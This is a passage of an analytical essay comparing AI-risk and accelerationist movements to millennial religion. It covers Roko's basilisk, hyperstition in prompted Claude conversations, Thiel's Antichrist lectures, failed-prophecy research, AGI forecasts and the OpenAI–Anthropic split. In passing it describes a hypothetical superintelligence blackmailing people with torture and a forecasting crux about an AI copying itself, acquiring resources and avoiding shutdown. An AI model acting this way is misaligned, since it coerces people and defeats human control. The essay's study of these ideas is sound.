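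Geraci thinks these hopes come from the surrounding Jewish and Christian culture, and he uses Japan as a comparison. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and Japanese writers have treated robots as part of a sacred world rather than as a way to escape it. The contrast makes a cultural influence plausible, though Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. The evidence also comes mainly from two optimists, so it is much stronger for people who hope to upload their minds than for people who fear that AI will kill them.

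In *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) argues that millennial thinking leads people to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks, and to respond to them fatalistically or in other unsuitable ways. In 2012 he called the Singularitarians a "millennialist spinoff sect" of transhumanism, and the Singularity Institute its "messianic" version. He thought a small group building a godlike machine to protect humanity from other machines was engaged in magical thinking.

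Hughes was also describing his rivals, since he belonged to the left wing of the World Transhumanist Association. In surveys he ran between 2003 and 2007, the association's members included twice as many left-wingers as libertarians and conservatives. He reports that in 2009 libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned to take over its board and pushed the left out, and that Peter Thiel's donations then helped them to dominate the wider movement. If this is right, the larger side lost to the better-organised and better-funded one. Millennial belief may have made the Singularitarians keener, but the fight Hughes describes was over board seats, as the organisational explanation predicts.

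### Roko's Basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko proposed a thought experiment that is probably the closest thing the community has to a doctrine of hell. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner it exists, the more suffering it can prevent, so it has reason to want people in the past to hurry. It cannot change the past, but people can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to torture copies of anyone who knew it was possible and failed to help build it, they may help out of fear. People who have never heard the argument are safe, because the threat cannot influence them. Readers therefore named it after the basilisk, a mythical monster that harms anyone who looks at it.

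Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the original post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers. The ban helped to make it famous.

A serious gap in the argument is that the machine would have no obvious reason to carry out its threat, since torturing people once it exists will not make it exist any sooner. Yudkowsky's decision theory does not clearly supply a reason. Its predictable policies might seem to justify following through, but under the same theory people should refuse blackmail, which would leave the machine with nothing to gain from the threat.

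Last Word on Nothing, a science blog, compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should believe in God because disbelief risks hell. In both cases,

expected loss = probability that the threat is real × size of the loss.

If the loss is infinite, so is the expected loss, however small the probability. But someone can just as easily imagine a machine that tortures everyone who did help to build it. That expected loss is infinite too, so the calculation gives no reason either to help or not to help. The usual argument about AI risk depends on how likely the disaster is. Cutting the chance that AI will kill everyone from 10 per cent to 5 per cent would halve the expected loss, and someone persuaded by this argument would stop worrying if the chance fell close enough to zero.

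In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns in a setting whose members consider it secular. She has good grounds for this, and some LessWrong members themselves noticed the resemblance to Pascal's wager. It is much less clear how many of them ever believed the threat. Elon Musk and the musician Grimes met through a shared joke about the basilisk.

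### Hyperstition

If the basilisk worked at all, it would work by making people bring about what they feared. It would then be an example of what Nick Land calls hyperstition, a belief that helps make itself true.

Hyperstition may now also work through chatbots, because they learn from what people write about AI. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), by Singler and the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, examines two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He opened the first, which ran to 43,000 words, with a prompt from LessWrong that asks the model to whisper so that nobody will notice. He later brought up hyperstition and invited the model to dream itself into existence. He opened the second with a prompt adapted from one by Karan Malhotra, of the AI company Nous Research, that has the model play an imaginary computer with godlike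 powers.

When Shanahan invoked the future Buddha Maitreya, the model produced a speech by Maitreya as "the prophesied World Teacher", the figure Besant had promised a century earlier. Singler and Shanahan traced much of the imagery to existing religions, science fiction and writing about the singularity. For example, the word "mindfire" goes back to Moravec's vision of thinking machines spreading through the universe.

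They set aside whether anything the model wrote about itself was true, as ethnographers do with the people they interview, and suggest thinking of the model as playing a character. Shanahan had also coaxed it heavily towards these themes, so the conversations show that a model can reproduce millennial ideas on request. To count as hyperstition, those ideas would also have to change how later models behave. That could happen if people post such transcripts online and companies train new models on them, but two conversations with one model cannot test whether it does.

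### Whether the quarrel is a religious schism

*The Singularity is Nigh!*, an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, compares both camps to religious sects. The *Economist* first published it in 2023, under a headline that likened the rift over AI to a religious schism. Farrell begins with Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago, with Isaac Newton as its chief saint and a 21-member council to direct science. Friedrich Hayek later mocked this "religion of the engineers" and its collapse into feuding sects. In Farrell's account, AI's engineers now have two sects of their own, both accidental by-products of science fiction. One worships progress and has made a saint of Hayek, while the other is terrified of godlike machines.

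His best-known evidence is that Andreessen's manifesto uses "we believe" 113 times in about 5,200 words, which leads him to call it a Nicene Creed for the cult of progress. The count shows that Andreessen borrowed the form of a creed, but manifestos are often repetitive, and one about a secular subject such as tax reform could use the phrase just as often. The e/acc founders' description of their movement as a "meta-religion" is more direct evidence, though they also liked to joke and may not have been serious.

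Farrell's "schism" is a metaphor, since e/acc never broke away from the rationalists. He also complains, more practically, that the quarrel crowds out other questions. The main event at the British government's AI summit in November 2023 dealt with existential risk and AI's promise, while other questions went to a side event called the "AI Fringe". That criticism would hold even if neither camp resembled a religion.

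### From resemblance to falsehood

People who call these beliefs religious often mean that nobody should take them seriously, but they seldom set out the reasoning. It seems to go like this:

1. Beliefs about superintelligence resemble religious beliefs.
2. People hold beliefs of that kind because they need them, whatever the evidence.
3. The beliefs are therefore probably false.

Belief in the singularity resembles apocalyptic religion in some respects but not others. Hughes quotes a reply, presumably added to Wikipedia by a Singularitarian, that lists how the singularity differs from the Rapture, in which God takes believers up to heaven. According to the reply, the outcome of the singularity is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders get no special treatment, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. Moravec's readers might question the claim about insiders, and Roko's readers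 might question the one about revenge. The list is more accurate for the safety-focused camp, whose members expect to die with everyone else if they fail.

The claim that these beliefs satisfy a need is plausible for some people. Transhumanists say openly that they do not want to die. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein recalls a joke from his training as a humanist chaplain, in which the rabbi Sherwin Wine said he had always said there was no God but "never said there wouldn't be one in the future". It is harder to see what need people satisfy by believing that their children will soon be dead. Perhaps the belief makes them feel important. But Yudkowsky started with the comforting belief that a superintelligence would be good, and gave it up.

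Even if need explained every one of these beliefs, they might still be true. Bayes' rule shows what a reader should conclude:

odds after = odds before × (chance that people would believe it if it were true ÷ chance that they would believe it if it were false).

If people believe in AI catastrophe purely out of need, they would be just as likely to believe in it whether or not it was coming. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, so their belief should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. A reader whose own study of the evidence suggested a 10 per cent risk should stay at 10 per cent. One who had gone up to 20 per cent only because so many clever people were worried should return to 10. Neither has any reason to go to zero. Many people in the 1950s spoke of nuclear war in the language of the Book of Revelation, although the danger came from weapons that worked.

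A better sceptical argument is based on earlier predictions. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, compares fears of superintelligence with a list of dates on which people expected the apocalypse. All those predictions failed, which is a good reason to distrust confident announcements of the end. But nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so such a list could contain only failures. Most of the prophets were also interpreting scripture, so their failures are weak evidence about forecasts based on how fast machines are improving.

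The comparison is more useful for explaining how people behave. People who expect either paradise or extinction within their lifetime have an obvious reason to give up ordinary careers for the cause and to find colleagues who share the expectation. Wessinger also describes "radical dualism", the habit of dividing the world into good and evil, which she finds in revolutionary movements of both the catastrophic and progressive types. People who think this way cannot easily compromise, because they believe their opponents are preventing humanity's salvation. Andreessen came close to this view when he called deaths that faster AI development could have prevented a form of murder.

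However, the high stakes would explain much of this even without a religious pattern. A doctor who thinks half a dose will kill the patient will not compromise on the dose. But high stakes do not reliably produce fervour. In 2012 Hughes was puzzled that so few people who feared an AI apocalypse had done more than give a few dollars to research.

Who believers think is in charge seems to matter more. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports on a study which found that Americans' beliefs about the end of the world predict how they respond to threats such as climate change and AI. Those who thought divine forces control the apocalypse were less willing to support preventive measures, according to UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. The safety-focused camp is the opposite of fatalistic on this point, since it thinks people are causing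 the danger and can stop.

Calling a group a religion or a cult can also change how outsiders treat it. Wessinger argues that federal agents' view of the Branch Davidians as a "cult" played a major part in the violence at Waco, Texas, in 1993, where 76 members died on the last day of a siege. The AI camps are in no such danger, but her finding that millennialists' beliefs become more catastrophic when they feel persecuted suggests that ridicule is unlikely to calm them.

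### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel expresses his views in openly religious terms. In September and October 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist, each about two hours long, at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The *Washington Post* obtained recordings. According to an account in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, Thiel called critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and argued that limits on technology threaten to bring about a worldwide totalitarian government. Gizmodo quotes his view that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel was once the main backer of Yudkowsky's institute.

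Thiel developed the idea in two essays that he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the second, from July 2026. Thiel and Wolfe draw on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov in which the Antichrist is a charming humanitarian who wins power by promising peace. They link him to the biblical warning about people who promise "peace and safety", and expect a modern Antichrist to use existential risk as an excuse to take control. In their view, campaigners like Thunberg and Yudkowsky would be helping him without knowing it.

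Thiel's view includes a reasonable secular argument. A body strong enough to stop AI research everywhere could abuse its power, and a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential catastrophe. Buterin has made a similar point in secular terms. People can answer it by proposing limits on the body's powers, or a treaty between states that remain independent. Thiel's religious version leaves little to negotiate. Lichtenberg objects that if regulators serve the Antichrist, nobody can discuss any regulation in good faith.

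Lichtenberg also observes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose company Palantir sells surveillance software to governments. This coincidence is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it does not refute it, just as a transhumanist's fear of death does not refute the argument for transhumanism. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's theology may be sincere.

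Other Christians had already invoked the Antichrist against Thiel's side. Hughes's 2012 article describes conservative critics who expected transhumanism to play a part in the struggle between Christians and the Antichrist, and a retired minister, Tom Horn, who thought Satan would use transhumanist technologies to breed demon-human hybrids. Either camp can therefore use the same prophecy to support its position.

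Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026, where Catholics disagreed about them. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, called Thiel a political theologian who had radicalised Western ideas such as individuality and competition. *Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, objected that he "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" and that his Antichrist could be anyone who sets limits to progress. But an institute at the Catholic University of America helped to organise the event, and its Italian partner, an association with ties to the far right, praised Thiel's courage (Bove, 2026, *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome*).

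Thiel then attacked Pope Leo XIV, saying at a festival in Aspen on 30 June that the pope was inadvertently serving the Chinese Communist Party by criticising AI, according to Raw Story's *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026). He attacked the pope again in Berlin on 24 September. In *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists*, the Catholic writer Christopher Hale (2026) counted this as the third attack and complained that Vice President JD Vance, who credits Thiel with helping him return to his faith, had said nothing.

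## What happens when predicted dates pass

People who expect the world to change completely sometimes name a date, and then the date passes. The best-known theory of what they do next comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They argued that believers will try harder than before to convert others, provided that five conditions hold:

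1. The believers are convinced, and the belief affects how they live.
2. They have done something for it that they cannot easily undo, such as giving up a job.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and the believers recognise this.
5. They have other believers to support them.

Someone in this position finds it hard to give up the belief but cannot deny what happened. Winning converts helps, because a belief seems more credible when more people share it.

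### The flood that did not come

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, thought aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. The researchers and several paid observers pretended to believe and joined the group to compare how much it recruited before and after the date.

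According to the book, the group mostly avoided publicity until the saucers failed to come. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. Members then began contacting the newspapers they had been turning away, and the researchers took this as the burst of recruiting they had predicted.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes most of this, using the researchers' own notes from Festinger's newly unsealed papers. He found plenty of recruiting before the date. The university dismissed Laughead that December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. *When Prophecy Fails* says that nobody published the letter he sent to more than fifty editors and publishers, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September. The book also counts the hour-plus Martin spent explaining her ideas to a man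 selling cemetery plots in early December as part of a quiet period, but counts the hour and a half she spent with an air force sergeant on 18 December as energetic recruiting.

The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual role. When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation, walked out, and asked Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead replied passionately that he had given up too much to stop believing, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken had gone back inside and announced that his doubts were gone.

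The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She kept teaching about aliens under another name, but none of the 24 volumes her later followers compiled contains a defense of the prophecy.

Kelly's evidence badly undermines the claim about recruiting, but his own claim that belief in the prophecy died is a little less secure. He found no record of the Laugheads recanting, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer on a different psychic's word. Threats to put Martin in a mental hospital also helped to scatter the group, so it is hard to know how long it would have lasted without them. *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong post, points out that Yudkowsky's essay on evaporative cooling relied on the book. The mechanism Yudkowsky proposed could still work, but it has lost a well-known example of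 what it was meant to explain.

### Other groups whose prophecies failed

Studies of other groups gave the theory little support even before Kelly opened the archive. A 1962 study of a Pentecostal group found no surge in recruiting. A Baha'i group that wrongly predicted an apocalypse became smaller and less enthusiastic. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates harmed their recruiting.

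Two influential reviews, by Gordon Melton in 1985 and Lorne Dawson in 1999, nevertheless concluded that religious groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that surviving groups are much easier to find. Suppose that 100 groups make a failed prediction and 20 survive. If scholars hear of all the survivors but only a tenth of the 80 that dissolved, they will know of 28 groups, and survival will seem to be the usual outcome:

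20 ÷ 28 ≈ 71 per cent, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

Kelly also checked the five groups that Melton cited as survivors. Two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth.

Most of the theory has not held up as a claim about movements. Some movements survive a failed prediction, as the Jehovah's Witnesses have, and members who stay usually find an explanation for the failure. But there is no good evidence that believers generally recruit harder afterward, and some recruit less. Psychologists have also tested cognitive dissonance in individuals with many laboratory experiments, which do not depend on what happened in Martin's house.

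### The futurists' dates

Most of the dates that futurists have given are still to come.

| Who and when | Prediction | Position in December 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Singularity by 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed | Had turned from speed to safety before 2010 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, singularity by 2045 | Not yet due | Repeated both dates in 2024 |
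| Andreessen, 2023 | Falling prices and abundance | No date given | Nothing to revise |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any person by about the end of 2025 | Missed | Moved to the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | A few months left | Its chief executive now urges a slower pace |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027 | Not yet due; progress somewhat slower than they described | Revised the forecast several times, in both directions |
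| Altman, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due | Said from the start that OpenAI might fail |

Yudkowsky's date is weak evidence about Festinger's theory because it was a target as much as a forecast, and he changed his mind years before it passed because of an argument about machines' goals. Musk's is a better example of a date that keeps moving. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, an essay on the EA Forum, lists his claim about the end of 2026 as the most aggressive by any prominent forecaster. But Musk also runs a company that needs investors, so he has a reason unrelated to dissonance to name early dates.

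The best record comes from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. In *AI 2027*, he described how AI might develop over the next few years and warned that much of it was guesswork. The post that launched the scenario on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the forecasters had backed down, under headlines like the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the reports had compared the forecasters' original most likely year, 2027, with their new medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The most likely year can come well before the median if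 the forecaster thinks AGI might also take decades. When the AI 2027 scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his colleague Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, a smaller delay than the headlines implied.

Medians also move later as time passes without AGI, even if forecasters don't change their minds. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster was sure AGI would arrive within ten years and thought each year equally likely. Their median was the end of 2029. If two years pass without AGI, eight equally likely years remain, and the median becomes the end of 2030. This effect is too small to explain Kokotajlo's shift of more than two years in nine months, so he must also have changed his view.

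His earlier changes had brought his median closer, from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent. He had therefore made the personal commitment that Festinger's theory requires, but a year later he still moved the date further into the future.

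In the spring of 2026 he moved his median date for an "automated coder" forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. FutureSearch (2026), a rival group of forecasters, found that the team had drifted towards FutureSearch's own later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back". People who were only rescuing a belief would have less reason to move their dates earlier as well as later.

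### Revising a forecast or rescuing a belief

Changing a predicted date is reasonable if the evidence has changed, but some forecasters may do it only to avoid admitting a mistake, and outsiders can't always tell which has happened. A useful test is whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count against the prediction.

Kurzweil's prediction is the easiest to check. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test, by convincing judges that it was human, before the end of 2029. Andreessen gives no date for the abundance he predicts, so it can always come later. Musk gives dates, but there is no agreed way to measure "smarter than any person". Anthropic's forecast was also vague, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticised the company for making no intermediate predictions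 that people could check sooner. The post proposed a more precise definition and gave the forecast about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, mostly passes, because it described each period in detail and then graded itself. In August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It marked itself wrong for predicting that the Chinese government would have merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026. But it also announced that its future forecasts would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasting this way is sensible when governments are considering a slowdown, but if AGI is late, the team could blame regulation. Readers will then need to check whether any regulation actually slowed the work.

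The most extreme claims in both camps are the hardest to test. Yudkowsky can always say that AI has not killed everyone because it isn't powerful enough yet, and Verdon can say every year that nothing has gone wrong. Either could still be right, but nobody can test their claims early unless they say what they expect to happen in the meantime.

Sceptics about AI progress should have to meet the same standard. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In November 2026 the evaluator METR found that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year that comes to

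2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10 times.

Anyone who expected progress to stall by now was wrong, at least about software, where METR does most of its testing. Sceptics who predicted that software would improve faster than other work can still make that argument, but those who thought of it only after seeing the results are using it to save their original belief. Marcus has since made a more specific prediction, betting Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

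### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

If both sides said in advance what would change their minds, they might at least come closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The worried group were experts recommended by the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists.

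Participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking online. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates the most.

| Group | Median chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

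Even this small change had little to do with persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out. The definition of catastrophe was also narrow, covering only extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the economy tiny for a million years. A future in which people live comfortably but permanently under machine control would not have counted.

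Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

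Rosenberg and colleagues give an example that helps to explain why such questions move people so little. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance of a reassuring result, which would lower their estimate to 6.2 per cent. Without that result, the estimate would rise to 29.7 per cent. The two possibilities have to average out to the present estimate:

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 ≈ 25 per cent.

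So the most likely outcome, even with a good question, is a change of less than five points.

The groups disagreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years they gave similar chances, 40 and 30 per cent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group reasoned from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

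For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their views only for good reasons. Group loyalty would produce the same result, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a very large disagreement can persist when there is no company or budget to fight over.

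Small changes in belief are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, and only about 34 per cent reported that anyone had changed their beliefs. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the AI study, treats it as a test of the method's limits.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, so the results do not show which group to trust about 2100. Both groups underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. An AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters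 expected it.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, the panel revisited for the first time a question about AGI that it had answered the previous summer. Asking people the same question repeatedly makes it much harder for them to misremember what they used to think.

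The Forecasting Research Institute has also probably settled one disagreement about AI's progress. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* One reader complained that the institute's test was too demanding because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched the superforecasters anyway.

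## Splits inside OpenAI and the founding of rival laboratories

Disagreement about AI is harder to live with for people who run a laboratory together than for forecasters, who can wait to see who was right. The people running a laboratory have to decide how large a model to train, who may use it and who is in charge.

### Laboratories founded out of distrust

In 2008 Shane Legg argued to Yudkowsky that a careful project would probably not be the first to reach AGI. Two years later Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind with the aim of getting there first. Their first big investor was Peter Thiel, whom they met through the Singularity Summit, the annual conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Yet in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg named AI as his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

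DeepMind's founders persuaded Google to promise an ethics board when it bought the company in 2014. They then spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and in 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had refused. Under the organisational theory, a schism was likely because a large body had absorbed a small one and was denying it autonomy, but no rival DeepMind appeared. DeepMind relied on Google for money and computers, whereas a dissatisfied congregation usually has its own building and income.

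Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to put together a rival offer when Google bought it. He says he had also argued about AI with Larry Page, a Google co-founder and close friend. Page was not troubled by the idea that machines might replace people, and called Musk a "speciesist" for taking humanity's side. Musk says the friendship ended only when he recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever away from Google.

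Sutskever's new employer was OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman had written to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They launched OpenAI as a nonprofit that December, with co-founders including Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a programmer from the payments company Stripe. OpenAI was a new competitor to DeepMind, started by people who did not trust it, rather than a breakaway, since the two groups of founders had never belonged to the same organization.

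They soon distrusted each other as well. In a September 2017 email, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit, Sutskever and Brockman reminded him that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship and objected to a structure that would let him become the dictator. Musk left early in 2018 without taking a group with him, and did not start his own AI company, xAI, until 2023.

### From the group house to the first layoffs

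The most detailed account of the next split is a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, based on interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and with people close to the leaders. The Greek newspaper To Vima republished it in 2026.

Their story starts in a shared house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Google, lived with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman knew Daniela from Stripe and often visited. In early 2016 Brockman argued with Dario and Karnofsky about whom AI's makers should tell if the technology was about to change everyone's life. Brockman wanted to tell all 300 million Americans, while Dario preferred to tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast AI was developing.

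Years later Brockman came to think this exchange showed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is probably hindsight. Amodei still joined OpenAI a few months after the argument, and he now warns the public about AI more loudly than almost any other executive.

The first serious damage came in 2017. A project to train AI agents to use computers as people do was going badly, and Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then fired between 10 and 20 per cent of its 60 staff. Amodei thought this needlessly cruel. One of those fired later co-founded Anthropic.

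That autumn, a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate between the AI companies and the US government, and eventually help countries coordinate with each other. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, but Amodei thought it close to treason and considered resigning.

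After Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei stayed on condition that those two would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job.

### The language project and Microsoft's money

The next fight was over the company's most promising research, the GPT series of language models. Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for it, and Brockman wanted to join the project. Dario Amodei, the research director, wanted to keep him out. Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman in. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections, including that Radford did not want to work with Brockman. Radford was mortified that executives were using his preferences in their own quarrel. Altman and Brockman gave way.

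In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes, quotes a *Financial Times* report from May 2021 in which two people familiar with the split attributed it to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after this deal. *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, helps explain why the deal mattered. Amodei took the possibility that AI might devastate civilisation far more seriously than Altman did. He also thought that Altman had not been open about the Microsoft deal, and that he won people's agreement by telling them what they wanted to hear. Amodei thought such behaviour by the head of an AGI laboratory could endanger everyone.

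Amodei also felt he was getting too little credit. He was annoyed that Brockman discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018 Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei discovered that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that nobody had told him about. In November 2019 Altman agreed to make him vice president of research and to give him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In his email to the board, Altman added that Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

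A few months later Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it, and Daniela called in the executive Altman had named as his source, who said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the siblings began shouting at him. By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked his executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman's review accused Daniela of inventing bureaucratic procedures to get her way, and she rebutted it point by point.

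Towards the end of the year a group formed around Dario Amodei to start its own company. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a long memo contrasting market companies, such as OpenAI, which try to make the world better by selling useful products, with public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with AGI's dangers and opportunities. He thought the ideal was 75 per cent public good and 25 per cent market. Within weeks he, Daniela and nearly a dozen others had left.

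### What the two theories explain

The founding of Anthropic meets all four tests for a schism: OpenAI had been a single organisation, a group left it together, they built a direct rival, and both companies claim to be the one developing AGI for humanity's benefit. None of the divisions among the Extropians, the rationalists or e/acc met all four.

The founders at first described the split more gently. In a March 2022 interview that Matuschak quotes, Dario Amodei said the group had been making a "focused bet" on scaling and safety inside a larger organisation, and wanted an organisation wholly devoted to that bet. By 2026 he was likening OpenAI to a tobacco company and calling it "mendacious" in a message to his staff.

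| Fact about the split | Defence of identity | Resistance to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| It came within two years of a new legal form and a new main funder | Yes, if members thought these changed OpenAI's purpose | Yes |
| The leavers included people who ran the language project | No | Yes |
| Amodei asked to report to the board | Partly, as a way to get a hearing | Yes |
| Amodei wrote the memo on public-good companies | Yes | No |
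| The founders feared AI more than the executives who stayed | Yes | No |
| Amodei was angry about credit and the Obama meeting | No | No |
| Altman seemed to make promises that conflicted | No | No |

In Sani and Reicher's account, a schism requires both a change that subverts the group's identity and objections that go unheard. A nonprofit taking $1 billion from Microsoft is a good candidate for such a change, and the memo comes close to saying that OpenAI had become a different kind of organisation. It is less clear that Amodei's objections went unheard. He kept a co-founder off the company's most important project, he won a promotion, and his brother-in-law had a seat on the board. But the promotion came with a promise to criticise less, and Altman treated complaints to the board as a plot. Amodei may have been able to win arguments about staffing but unable to get a hearing for his objections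 to Altman.

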